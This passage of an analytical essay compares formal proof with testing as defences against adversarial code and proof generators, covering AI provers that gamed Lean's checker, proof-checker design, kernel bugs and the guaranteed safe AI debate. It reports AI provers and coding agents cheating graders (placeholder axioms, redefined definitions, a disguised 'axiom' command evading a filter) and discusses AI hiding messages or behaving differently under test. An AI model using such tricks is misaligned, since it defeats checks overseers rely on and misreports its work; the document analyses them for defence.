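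The model could have exploited the bug without understanding it. People also ask Lean for suggestions when they are stuck, and training would have reinforced this habit in the model whenever it happened to produce a success.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) later measured how much the bug could distort a score. They ran the smaller version of DeepSeek's model on 659 PutnamBench problems. In some runs the model made separate attempts at each problem. In others a tree search guided it towards lines of argument that had led to compiled proofs. Vamshi and Yang had Lean list the axioms used in every compiled proof, which exposes a hidden placeholder.

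| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with a compiled proof | Rejected by the audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The figure that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 19 rejections among 44 compiled proofs, comes from the last row. Going from 32 to 128 separate attempts added only one proof that survived the audit and four that did not. The problems still unsolved after 32 attempts were presumably harder, which would explain why a larger share of the proofs accepted after that point were false. Tree search found more proofs of both kinds. At 128 attempts, about 43% of its accepted proofs were false, compared with 44% for separate attempts, so there is little sign that tree search itself made exploiting the bug more likely. These numbers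 are small and come from single runs.

The bug changed which model looked better. With tree search and 128 attempts, the rival model Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 36 problems. DeepSeek's model had 44 before the audit and 25 after it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues overstate the risk when they warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Vamshi and Yang tested Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, which had also trained with reinforcement learning, on an old version of Lean that still had the bug, and found no proof by either model that relied on a placeholder. DeepSeek's model never exploited the bug successfully on two sets of physics problems. A prover probably has to use a loophole in some early attempt before training can reinforce it. But Vamshi and Yang's audit looked only at axioms, so it could have missed a proof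 that altered the statement it was supposed to prove.

The Chinese company Meituan found a wider range of tricks while developing its own prover. Its report, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), describes nine patterns, found by analysing the output of a prover that had learned to game its reward. Five change what the theorem means, for example by replacing it with a trivial one of the same name or by adding a contradictory assumption. One adds an axiom, and another makes Lean stop processing the file before the theorem, so that a grader looking for error messages finds none. The other two rewrite Lean's notation or switch off its safety checks.

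One of the report's demonstrations uses a competition problem about a non-empty set S of positive whole numbers. Whenever n is in S, so is every positive whole number that divides 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to prove that S contains every positive whole number. The cheating version keeps the theorem's text the same but first redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other. Every positive whole number then divides 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ and so belongs to S, and the proof takes a few lines.

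Meituan's developers responded with a program that compares the structure of the original problem with that of the submitted file, and they used it in training along with Lean's proof check. Their table demonstrates each pattern but gives no frequencies, so it is better evidence of how varied the cheating was than of how common.

General coding agents have cheated in similar ways. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes submissions by two agents, Codex and OpenCode, to FormalQualBench, a benchmark from the company Math Inc. The submissions compiled but reached their goals through workarounds at the stage where Lean runs tactics. One submission assembled the word "axiom" from two fragments and had Lean run the resulting command. A text search for "axiom" would have missed it. An honest author who needed an axiom would have typed the word, so this looks like an attempt to get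 past a filter.

### Checkers for untrusted proofs

After the DeepSeek bug, Rute (2025) argued on the Lean forum that people needed a checker they could reasonably trust in adversarial situations, such as AI-generated proofs and cash prizes for theorems. He noted that many people thought DeepSeek should have used an existing tool, lean4checker, but he did not think it would have been enough. Lean4checker runs the contents of a compiled file through the kernel again, but it does not check that the file proves a particular theorem.

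Two tools do. SafeVerify came first, and the organisation that develops Lean now maintains the other, Comparator. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used Comparator to grade AI systems on unsolved mathematical problems. It works from two files, a trusted one with the statement and an untrusted one from the prover:

1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can change on the computer.
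2. It checks that the submitted theorem is identical to the trusted one, and that every definition the statement depends on is identical too.
3. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones.
4. It replays the whole submission through the kernel from the beginning, without relying on any result from the prover's own compilation.

The second step compares the theorems after Lean has worked out what each word refers to, so a theorem that uses a false version of "divides" would fail even though its text matches. The third step catches added axioms, however the author disguised them. It also catches placeholders and answers that depend on the compiler, because Lean represents both as extra axioms. The fourth step exposes a theorem that the prover slipped past the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom also ran the prover and the checker in separate containers without network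 access and transferred only the proof's source text from one to the other, so an agent would not have benefited from corrupting its own copy of Lean.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that Comparator deals with the bug behind the DeepSeek proofs. But the audit suggests that Comparator would have caught at least the proofs Vamshi and Yang found, because those proofs all depended on the placeholder's axiom, which Comparator forbids.

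Strict rules also reject some harmless proofs. In a sample from Meituan's report, the prover relies on the compiler to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The result is correct, but Comparator would reject the proof because accepting it requires trusting the compiler.

The same method works for verified programs. SafeVerify lets a submission fill in the blanks in the trusted file but not change anything else, so the school could write the specification and leave blanks for the bus program and its proof. If the school defined "enough" itself, this would also stop agents from choosing a convenient definition. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool's entry in Lean's package directory, lists two websites that already use it to check programs and proofs.

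### Comparing the checkers

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. SafeVerify accepted 147 solutions from Claude Opus 4.8, and Comparator accepted 144 from the same model's submissions. Comparator rejected five that SafeVerify had accepted, all for conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of computing resources.

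The difference therefore came from defective statements and resource limits rather than from cheating. Both tools accepted 142 of the 149 solutions that at least one accepted. This is good evidence that neither tool often makes mistakes that the other doesn't on this kind of material. It is weaker evidence about Lean's kernel, because both tools replay proofs through it and would probably share its errors.

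The extra protection takes time. Xin and colleagues ran 1,000 user requests from their service through three checkers. The median time per request was 96 seconds for Comparator, 10 seconds for SafeVerify, and about one second for their own tool, verify_proof. Verify_proof checks the statement and the axioms but skips the replay, on the assumption that everything in the environment entered through the kernel. They acknowledge that someone could deliberately write a false proof that passes, and recommend a stricter tool for hostile submissions.

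They found no such proof among the 1,000 requests, and verify_proof agreed with Comparator on all 938 that Comparator finished in time. But the two accepted only 58 of these. Even if the 58 were a random sample of accepted proofs, up to about 5% of all accepted proofs could still be false. The requests also came from users whom Xin and colleagues describe as cooperative. They recommend verify_proof for training provers too, where speed matters because a single step may involve thousands of proofs. This use is riskier because training would reinforce any false proof that passed. A developer could limit the risk by rechecking a random sample of the accepted proofs with Comparator and stopping training if any failed.

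### Bugs in the kernel

Adamczewski and Bloom list the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox as the things they still have to trust. In December 2025 Rute wrote on the Lean forum (Lean community, 2025) that he wanted Comparator to be "battle-tested" before people needed it. Several tests came the following summer, some of them with the help of AI.

Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if hostile code ran in the kernel's process. It did not affect Comparator, which keeps such code out of that process.

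The next bug was in Lean's kernel. The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account of it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof contained no placeholder, but it exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour.

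Comparator can also run a second kernel, nanoda, as Reservoir's *Comparator* explains. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Lean's release notes (2026) for 28 July report that Kumar had written a proof that exploited both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. A second kernel protects very well against accidents, because an honest proof would hardly ever run into a different bug in each kernel. But an attacker only has to find one bug in each and exploit both in the same proof. The second kernel does help by forcing the attacker to find another bug, though it is much less reassuring than multiplying two small probabilities would suggest.

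Lean's release notes (2026) for 10 August list another kernel bug that had affected users of Comparator unless they also ran a separate kernel. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, from a public collection of tests for kernels, records a false proof that the 10 August release still accepted and other kernels rejected. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a flaw outside the kernel.

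### A narrow task

So many bugs in one summer show that Lean's kernel was less reliable than its users had assumed. They do not show that reliable proof checking is hopeless, because a proof checker has an unusually narrow job. It determines whether a proof establishes a given statement from a given list of axioms, which does not depend on what anybody wanted. If a kernel accepts a contradiction, everyone agrees that it has a bug, and a single repair protects every later proof. People can also recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel to find out whether any relied on the bug.

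Graders that run tests on an agent's work are harder to repair in this way. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, in which the auditors asked three AI models to cheat. The models found ways to cheat in 409 tasks, or 22%. They often found several for the same task, so blocking one could leave others open. Each task also has its own criteria for success, so a repair to one grader may not work for another.

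A better proof checker does not make the trusted statement more accurate. Adamczewski thinks some of the 492 integer conjectures were probably mistranslated into Lean, and that the faulty versions are likely to be easier to settle than the real conjectures. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, an automated system translated 18 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about these problems, read each translation to confirm that it matched the original. Any mistake he missed would be in the trusted copy, and Comparator would require every submission to reproduce it.

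## Whether adversarial search favours proof or testing

To get a faulty program past a reliable proof checker, an adversary has to find a mistake in the specification, but it can get one past a test suite by finding inputs that nobody will try. Which defence is better depends partly on whether the adversary is an optimiser, which takes the easiest shortcut, or a saboteur, who hides one particular harm.

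### Random tests and hidden triggers

Suppose a fault affects one input in a million, and a tester runs the program on a billion inputs chosen at random. The chance that every test misses it is (1 − 10⁻⁶) to the power of a billion, or about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Three million tests would expose it 95% of the time. Random testing is therefore a very good way to find ordinary mistakes, as long as the tester can tell wrong answers from right ones.

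Now suppose the author has hidden the fault so that only one 64-bit value triggers it. The same billion tests will find it with a probability of 10⁹/2⁶⁴, or about 5 in 100 billion. Trying every value at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

If the program passes a billion random tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about three random inputs in a billion. This is true of the program with the trigger, but the bound doesn't apply when somebody who knows the trigger chooses the input. Schell made a similar complaint in 1979 about officials who summed up the threat to military computers as a single probability. He thought they could be implicitly assuming a random incident when the real danger was a planned attack.

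If the specification defines the correct output for every input, a program with a trigger that causes a wrong output violates the specification, so there is no valid proof that the program meets it. Nobody has to find the trigger, because the program's author has to prove that there isn't one.

A tester who can read the program has better odds. If the code compares its input with a stored value, the tester can try that value, and tools can do this automatically. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of checking a system from 0 to 10. They put tools that examine a program's internal states while choosing new inputs at level 5, one level above tools that see only its responses.

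But an author can store a cryptographic hash of the trigger, a scrambled version from which nobody can practically recover the original. A reader may notice the odd comparison but still cannot tell which input to try. An AI model may contain no readable comparison at all, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that someone could plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. Hashing does not help the author get past a proof requirement, since the proof would have to show that no input matches the hash.

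### Tests that a program can detect

Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in official tests but exceeded them in nearly all ordinary driving. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected these tests, in which a car follows a set pattern of speeds on rollers and nobody needs to steer. The software used signals such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running to identify a test, then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

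Repeating the official test would never have exposed the high emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found them by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, although they did not know the cause. The case is therefore evidence against predictable tests more than against testing in general.

A proof could also have exposed the software, but only with the right specification. Proving that emissions stay below the limit in all driving conditions would require a mathematical model of the engine and exhaust system. Proving that the steering wheel's position has no effect on the emission controls would be easier, but somebody would have had to think of that requirement. The software could then have relied on the pattern of speeds instead, which legitimate emission controls also use.

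Dalrymple and colleagues also worry that AI systems might detect features that occur only in the test environment and behave differently during tests. Tests can also mislead when nobody intends it. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate on similar roads is probably low. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, and that failure rate would no longer apply.

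### Schell's argument against penetration tests

A penetration test replaces random inputs with people who are trying to break in. Schell took part in several in the 1970s, and in his experience the teams found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM 370 that held sensitive procurement data, they asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. Another system, GCOS, left part of its password list in memory where a user could print it. An intelligence organisation then spent considerable effort repairing GCOS, and the team easily got round the repairs. Honeywell corrected every flaw the team had reported in Multics, but the corrections introduced a new one that let the team in again.

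Schell concluded that finding and patching holes was "little more than a game of wits", in which designers had to find every hole and an enemy needed only one. Suppose a system has 50 holes, the designers find and repair each with probability 0.9, and an attacker can find each with probability 0.5. The probability that the designers miss a given hole and the attacker finds it is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If the holes are independent, the attacker has a 92% chance of getting in. To reduce that to 5%, the designers would have to find and repair about 99.8% of the holes.

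Schell wrote that even junior and inexperienced professionals consistently succeeded when assigned to attack a system. This is strong evidence that the systems of the time were insecure, but weaker evidence about penetration tests of well-designed systems. Schell was also arguing for security kernels just after the Air Force had ended its programme to develop them.

His argument also applies when the attacking teams fail. He expected the greater danger then, because people would take the failure as evidence of security. New teams tended to find holes that earlier teams had missed, and most teams looked for accidental flaws that anyone might come across, not for trap doors. He wrote that the sun would burn out before anyone could try every possible program instead.

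Schell called a security kernel's design "penetration-proof" because evaluators could check it against a mathematical model. The claim was true only for attacks that the model represented, and covert channels were a known exception.

### Secret tests and watchful testers

Proof gives an adversary a fixed target, because a generator that must prove its own program correct has to know the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this demands more of the specification, since a proxy for harm may match people's judgement well in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if a system with strong planning abilities will be trying to satisfy it.

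Testers have the advantage that they can choose their inputs after the generator has finished. Suppose a program takes a shortcut that gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs. If the generator knows the tests, it can add a special case for each one and pass them all. If testers draw 1,000 new inputs at random, the program has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all. The advantage shrinks if the generator can keep resubmitting, because each verdict reveals something about the tests.

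New tests are therefore a good defence against the crude shortcuts that optimisers tend to find, but a poor one against a trigger that affects one input in 2⁶⁴. In Cowbell Packing, the programming task for which a trained model returned 0 every time, almost any test with a known answer would have exposed the shortcut, although the program had a valid proof.

A person who tries a program may also notice a harm that nobody thought to forbid, as with the school's two buses. But nobody watches a billion tests, so another program checks each output against an expected answer or a stated property, and it misses unstated harms much as a proof does.

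Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, described one such tool, Hypothesis, which he maintains. It is a library that generates random inputs and checks whether a program satisfies properties that its users have written down. He said that Hypothesis lets programmers write such properties instead of a full specification, which describes everything a system does. Programmers still have to think of the properties, but skipping the specification makes Hypothesis much easier to use than most proof tools. He estimated that about a million developers use it.

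Belief in a proof may also weaken a system's other defences, through the Titanic effect that De Millo and colleagues described. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, and a separate monitor stops 90% of attacks. The attacker's chance of success is then 2%. If a proof reduces the chance of a flaw to 5%, the attacker's chance falls to 0.5%. But if the designers respond to the proof by removing the monitor, the attacker's chance rises to 5%, which is higher than it was before the proof. This increase comes from removing the monitor, so designers can avoid it by keeping the monitor.

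### Whether a proof rules out code injection

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026) argues that, for one large class of attacks, the writer of a specification doesn't have to list every attack in advance, which nobody could do. In a code injection attack, an outsider sends input that the system ends up running as a program. For example, a message may be too long for the memory reserved for it and spill into memory that holds instructions. When engineers block the known methods, attackers invent others, such as stitching together fragments of the system's own code.

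The argument assumes that somebody has proved that the system meets its specification on every input:

1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that the system's programming language can express. Call this behaviour BAD.
2. Suppose that some input lets an attacker install and run any program.
3. The attacker could then install a program that does BAD.
4. The system would violate its specification, which contradicts the proof.
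5. So no such input exists.

The essay's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might state the exact sum for each request, or only require every output to be positive. An attacker who could run any program on the service could make it return zero, which violates both specifications. Proving that the service meets either specification therefore rules out this type of attack, even though neither mentions it.

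This is a good argument when the attackers are outsiders, because they choose only the inputs and the proof covers every input, including those that use attack methods nobody has invented yet. It is also a partial answer to Schell's game of wits, since the defender no longer has to think of every attack.

A proof rules out an attack only if the proof's model includes whatever the attack exploits. If the model treats memory as separate boxes that can never overflow, the proof does not rule out a real overflow. The essay relies on end-to-end verification to catch mistakes in the connections between components.

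The argument also rules out only attacks that give the outsider complete control. Suppose the adding service has an isolated final step that replaces any number below 1 with 1. An attacker who took over everything before that step could give other customers any wrong positive answer, and the service would still output only positive numbers. A specification that required exact sums would rule this out. The essay goes too far in suggesting that proof will block such attacks easily "if we manage to prove much of anything at all", because the protection depends on how much the specification forbids.

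The argument offers much less protection against the program's author. In the essay, "subversion" means taking over a running system, which Philip Myers called penetration. An author who can plant hidden functions during development does not need to inject code later.

Suppose the adding service runs on a computer that holds an encryption key, which is a non-negative whole number, and the service's author works for a spy. The author writes a program that adds correctly except when given two particular large numbers, for which it returns the key plus 1. Every output is positive, so the author can prove that the program meets the weaker specification. The spy sends the two numbers and subtracts 1 from the answer to get the key. Random tests would almost certainly miss the trigger, and the proof does not rule it out.

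The author exploits being free to choose among positive numbers, and how much one answer can reveal depends on how many answers the specification permits. If the specification requires the exact sum, the author has no choice of output and must use something else, such as a short delay before answering. The essay acknowledges that specifications can overlook timing leaks. Its reassurance about systems that learn applies only where the learned parts are separate modules that the specification doesn't mention.

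### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The AI safety researchers who put most faith in proof expect the program's author to be an AI system they cannot trust. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can check a proof without knowing whether the system that wrote it shares their aims, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. They would let AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. One checker they cite, for the system Metamath, is only 300 lines long. People would control the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. Computers, drones and laboratory machines would not act without a valid proof of safety.

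They also argue that only proof is enough, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof from the theory's axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they reason that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful hostile AI may find out how. This is reasonable as a claim about which proofs exist. But engineers have only the proofs that someone has found, and a safe system may have no proof short enough to find. The theorem also doesn't cover harms that the safety property leaves out.

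One of their examples shows a strength and a limit of the approach. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. If "valid" means that the password is on the system's list, a proof that the system meets this specification would rule out the extra password that Ken Thompson's altered compiler added, provided the proof covered the machine code. It would not stop someone who had stolen a password from the list.

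Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, later generalised the proposal into a framework consisting of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

Hatfield-Dodds objected that this left the problem unsolved and only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why. He added that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools.

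Andrew Dickson raised similar objections in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson pointed out that engineers had verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one the proof described. Nora Ammann, a contributor to the guaranteed safe AI framework, quotes the essay at length in her reply to both critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

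Ammann largely agrees that proofs about large AI models are out of reach, so model size is not the main disagreement. In a comment on her reply, Omohundro explains that he would verify what a model produces rather than the model itself. The model may compute a solution by any method, but a "gatekeeper" program blocks the solution unless it comes with a valid proof.

Whether the world model is accurate enough is harder to settle, and an adversary can change the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. They calculate that a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90% for ε = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000.

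The figure holds for a hostile AI only if ε is a true limit for every action the AI might take. Engineers who estimated ε from ordinary operation would have measured how often accidental errors in the model matter. An AI that searches for plans that look safe in the model may favour the rare plans that the model gets wrong. Its real ε could be far higher, even if it was not trying to deceive anyone.

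Ammann's answer is to build models whose errors can only overstate the danger. For example, a model need not predict a machine's exact temperature if it gives a correct upper limit of 50 degrees. If that limit holds for every possible action, a hostile planner cannot exploit the model's lack of detail. But the model may be too vague to be useful. If the specification requires the temperature to stay below 40 degrees, a 50-degree limit is not enough to prove that the machine is safe, even if it is.

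Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the framework, replied in a comment that it was "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind were feasible. He called the programme vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old. Ammann's examples make the idea plausible for machines that engineers understand well, but they do not show that it will work for an environment full of people.

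### Proofs about DNA

The two sides disagreed most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds said such a proof would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that predicting whether a virus was harmful would require simulating an entire human body.

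Ammann proposed a narrower check. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This would require a model of a tiny patch of the cell's surface instead of a whole body. But the check would block some useful gene therapies, because it would reject anything not shown to be safe.

However, Dalrymple and colleagues also wanted to stop people from making sequences that could help produce toxic chemicals, and the narrower check would miss any that do not code for a virus. Ammann was answering an objection about viruses and did not present the check as a complete safety specification, but an adversary would look for omissions like this one.

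Omohundro said the original proposal had been even simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. Engineers could state this requirement exactly and might be able to prove that the machine met it. But the board would have to judge which sequences were harmless, and an adversary might try to mislead the board or look for approved sequences that were dangerous in combination. The proof would still be valuable, because it would confine the adversary to those options and stop anyone from ordering a known pathogen.

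### Guarantees and monitors

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection in addition to proof. They would monitor a system while it runs, so that a backup can take over if the world stops matching the model. Ammann describes an arrangement where a capable controller runs a machine only while a simpler, trusted controller could still bring it back to safety. The proof then has to cover only the next step or two.

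Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is close to the Titanic effect. But the guarantee holds only relative to a model, so monitoring makes sense as a way to check that the model still fits. Officials or customers may hear "guaranteed" and miss this qualification. Another participant in the discussion, who works on the approach, thought its name was a misnomer if it was only one of several layers of protection.

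A monitor also has limits against an adversary. It can detect a departure from the model only in the quantities it measures, and a hostile system might cause damage through quantities it doesn't measure or act before the backup could respond.

The critics had also asked whether an AI system could hide messages in solutions that passed the check. Ammann proposed requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the system can only give that solution or decline. A specification of exact sums protected the adding service in the same way. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work has answers that people can verify and prove unique. Another pointed out that an AI system might still send information by answering some questions faster than others.

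Ammann made large concessions on scope. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and especially software, where proof could remove many of the flaws that attackers exploit. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but cite dangerous general AI to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair to some advocacy, including Tegmark and Omohundro's claim to have found the only path to controllable AI. It is less fair to Ammann, who says the approach will not solve every problem and argues only that it deserves serious investment.

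Omohundro blamed the continuing neglect of proof partly on De Millo and his co-authors, saying their 1979 paper had set computer science back by decades. The history of computer security gives this claim little support. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that verification of secure systems was no more common in the mid-1990s than in the mid-1980s, but they point to the same costs and shrinking market that had hurt the A1 systems, and to cuts in defence budgets after the Cold War.

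### Stated and unstated harms

The choice between proof and testing depends on whether anyone has specified the harm and on how often it occurs. The table assumes that the proof checker is sound and that the model matches the machine.

| | Harm on many inputs | Harm only on a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The specification forbids it | Proof rules it out, and tests will probably find it | Proof rules it out, but random tests will almost certainly miss it |
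| The specification does not mention it | Tests can reveal it if someone is watching | Neither is likely to reveal it |

Proof is a stronger defence than testing against harms that people can state precisely, such as a wrong sum or a read outside the program's own memory, and its advantage grows as the adversary gets better at hiding triggers. To find harms that nobody has stated, people have to run the program and watch what it does. If they notice that a sorting program is too slow, they can often add a time limit to the specification and prove that later versions meet it.

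The spy's adding service meets a specification that requires only positive outputs, but a rare trigger makes it do harm that the specification doesn't mention. A generator rewarded only for passing is unlikely to write such a program, because the trigger would add work without increasing the reward. A saboteur has good reason to write one, and could supply a valid proof and a perfect test record with it.

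## Defences that do not depend on trusting the generator

The spy's adding service was dangerous because its specification was loose and it ran on a computer that held a key. The company that commissioned it could have fixed either problem without knowing anything about the author. Several other defences also require no knowledge of the author, though each stops only some adversaries.

### Proof-carrying code

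In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee asked how an operating system could safely run machine code from a stranger. A digital signature shows who supplied the code, but even trusted people make errors and may act maliciously, as Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code*. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the supplier sends a proof with the code, and the recipient decides what the proof has to show.

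In one example, the operating system keeps a table with an entry for each user process. An entry has two words of memory, a tag and a data word. A user may supply code that the system runs with the address of that user's entry in a register called r0. The code may read both words, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may not touch any other memory. The method then works as follows:

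1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. This contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, a set of proof rules, and a precondition stating what the recipient guarantees when the code starts. Here the precondition states that the words at r0 and r0 + 8 are readable, and that the second is writable if the first is not zero.
2. The supplier writes the code and applies the procedure to it. Each instruction that reads or writes memory adds a condition to the formula.
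3. The supplier proves that the formula follows from the precondition, then sends the code and the proof.
4. The recipient applies the procedure to the code it has received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula.
5. If the proof is valid, the recipient runs the code as often as it likes without further checks.

Necula and Lee's sample program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. If a hostile supplier deletes the instruction that tests the tag, the formula requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. This does not follow from the precondition, so the formula has no valid proof.

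The recipient derives the formula from the code it will run, so a supplier cannot substitute a proof about a different program, the way Gemini tested its own corrected version of the sort. This also protects against tampering in transit. If someone changes the code, the old proof will probably not match the new formula, and if it does match, the changed code still satisfies the policy.

The recipient has to trust its proof checker, which took about five pages of C, and its own policy, where even a small mistake can be serious. The processor's registers hold 64 bits, so addition wraps round at 2⁶⁴. One of the published rules allows a proof to cancel an addition against a subtraction of the same number, provided that the original number is between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. Without that condition, a supplier could start from 2⁶⁴, add 0 and subtract 0. The machine's arithmetic gives 0, so the rule would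 prove that 2⁶⁴ equals 0, and from that contradiction the supplier could prove that any code was safe. Honest suppliers would probably never notice that the condition was missing, because they work with real addresses, which are always in range.

Proof-carrying code therefore stops a hostile developer who also writes the proof, but only from doing what the policy forbids. Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small programs that tell the operating system which network messages an application wants. Their policy limited what a filter could read and write, and it allowed only forward jumps, so that every filter would finish. It placed no condition on the filter's answer, so a filter that rejected every message would have passed. This was reasonable because a wrong answer mainly harms the application that supplied the filter. A recipient who relies on the answer needs a stronger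 policy. Their model of the processor also left out timing and the cache.

### Confining an unverified program

Some programs are too large or too obscure for anyone to prove much about them. Both sides in the dispute over guaranteed safe AI agreed that large AI models are an example. The alternative is to verify only the component that restricts such a program. This is the idea behind the reference monitor, which checks every access to data.

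seL4 is the best-known modern component of this kind. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes its proof as connecting three descriptions of the system: an abstract model, the C source code and the machine code. Each serves as the specification for the one below it, and further proofs show that the abstract model protects confidentiality and integrity. Since the chain reaches the machine code, a corrupt compiler could not add a trap door to the kernel without breaking the proof. If the adding service ran on such a kernel without permission to read the key, its author could still make it return wrong sums, but it would have no key to send.

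Confinement can also take place inside a single program. Necula and Lee compared their proof-carrying filters with two methods that check a filter as it runs. In one, an interpreter carries out the filter's instructions and stops it if an instruction would read outside the message. Interpreted filters were about ten times slower than proof-carrying ones. For the most complicated address calculation they tried, the faster running time had made up for the time spent checking the proof after about 1,200 messages, or roughly a second of traffic on their network.

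The other method, software fault isolation, inserts a check before each risky memory operation. Filters with proofs ran about 25% faster than filters with these checks. The checks also enforced a cruder rule, since they let a filter read a whole 2,048-byte block however short the message was. A filter written in good faith has no reason to read past the end of a 64-byte message, but the remaining 1,984 bytes might include part of someone else's earlier message.

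Necula and Lee went on to prove that filters with inserted checks obeyed their policy. The recipient then doesn't have to trust the tool that inserted the checks, and the proof is easier for the supplier to write because each check establishes a fact the proof needs.

A confined program can still misuse its legitimate access. A payroll program has to read salaries and write payments, so no access rule will stop it from paying the wrong person. A confined program may also leak data through a covert channel, such as the processor's cache.

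### Leaving the program fewer choices

Suppose the adding service needs the key to decrypt its customers' requests, so the company cannot withhold it. If the specification requires only that each answer be a positive 32-bit signed integer, the program can choose among 2³¹ − 1 answers, and each answer can carry almost 31 bits of information. Eight answers would carry less than 248 bits, so a 256-bit key takes nine requests. The program can cut the key into nine pieces of at most 30 bits and answer each request with one piece plus 1.

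More generally, if a specification permits N answers to a request, an answer can carry up to log₂ N bits. A specification that requires the exact sum permits only one answer, which can carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

The attacker can choose the request, so the relevant N is the largest that any request allows, however rare that request is in ordinary use. *Verus-SpecGym* illustrates its terms with a program that must find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list of up to 200,000 numbers. One of its faulty specifications accepts any position of the number, which matters only if the list has repeats. If an attacker submits 200,000 copies of the same number, the program can choose among 200,000 positions, which gives it about 17.6 bits per request. Sending the key would then take 15 requests. Most users would not mind which copy the program found, and an honest program might well return one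 from the middle.

Yang and colleagues give an example of a specification with no such freedom. The program receives a list, sorts the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the others where they are, so [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2] becomes [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5]. Their specification requires that the output be a rearrangement of the input, that the other positions keep their values, and that the numbers at every third position be in ascending order. Only one output for each input meets all three conditions. If someone forgot the first condition, the program could put any ascending numbers at every third position. Because the specification uses integers with no upper limit, a single answer could then carry any amount of information.

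Exact specifications are possible when the request determines the answer, as it does for adding numbers or decompressing a file. If several answers are equally good, a tie-breaking rule can sometimes make the specification exact. A route planner might have to return the shortest route and, if there are several, the one whose list of street names comes first alphabetically. This makes the proof harder, because the author has to show that no other route is shorter and that no equally short one comes earlier alphabetically, not just that the route reaches its destination.

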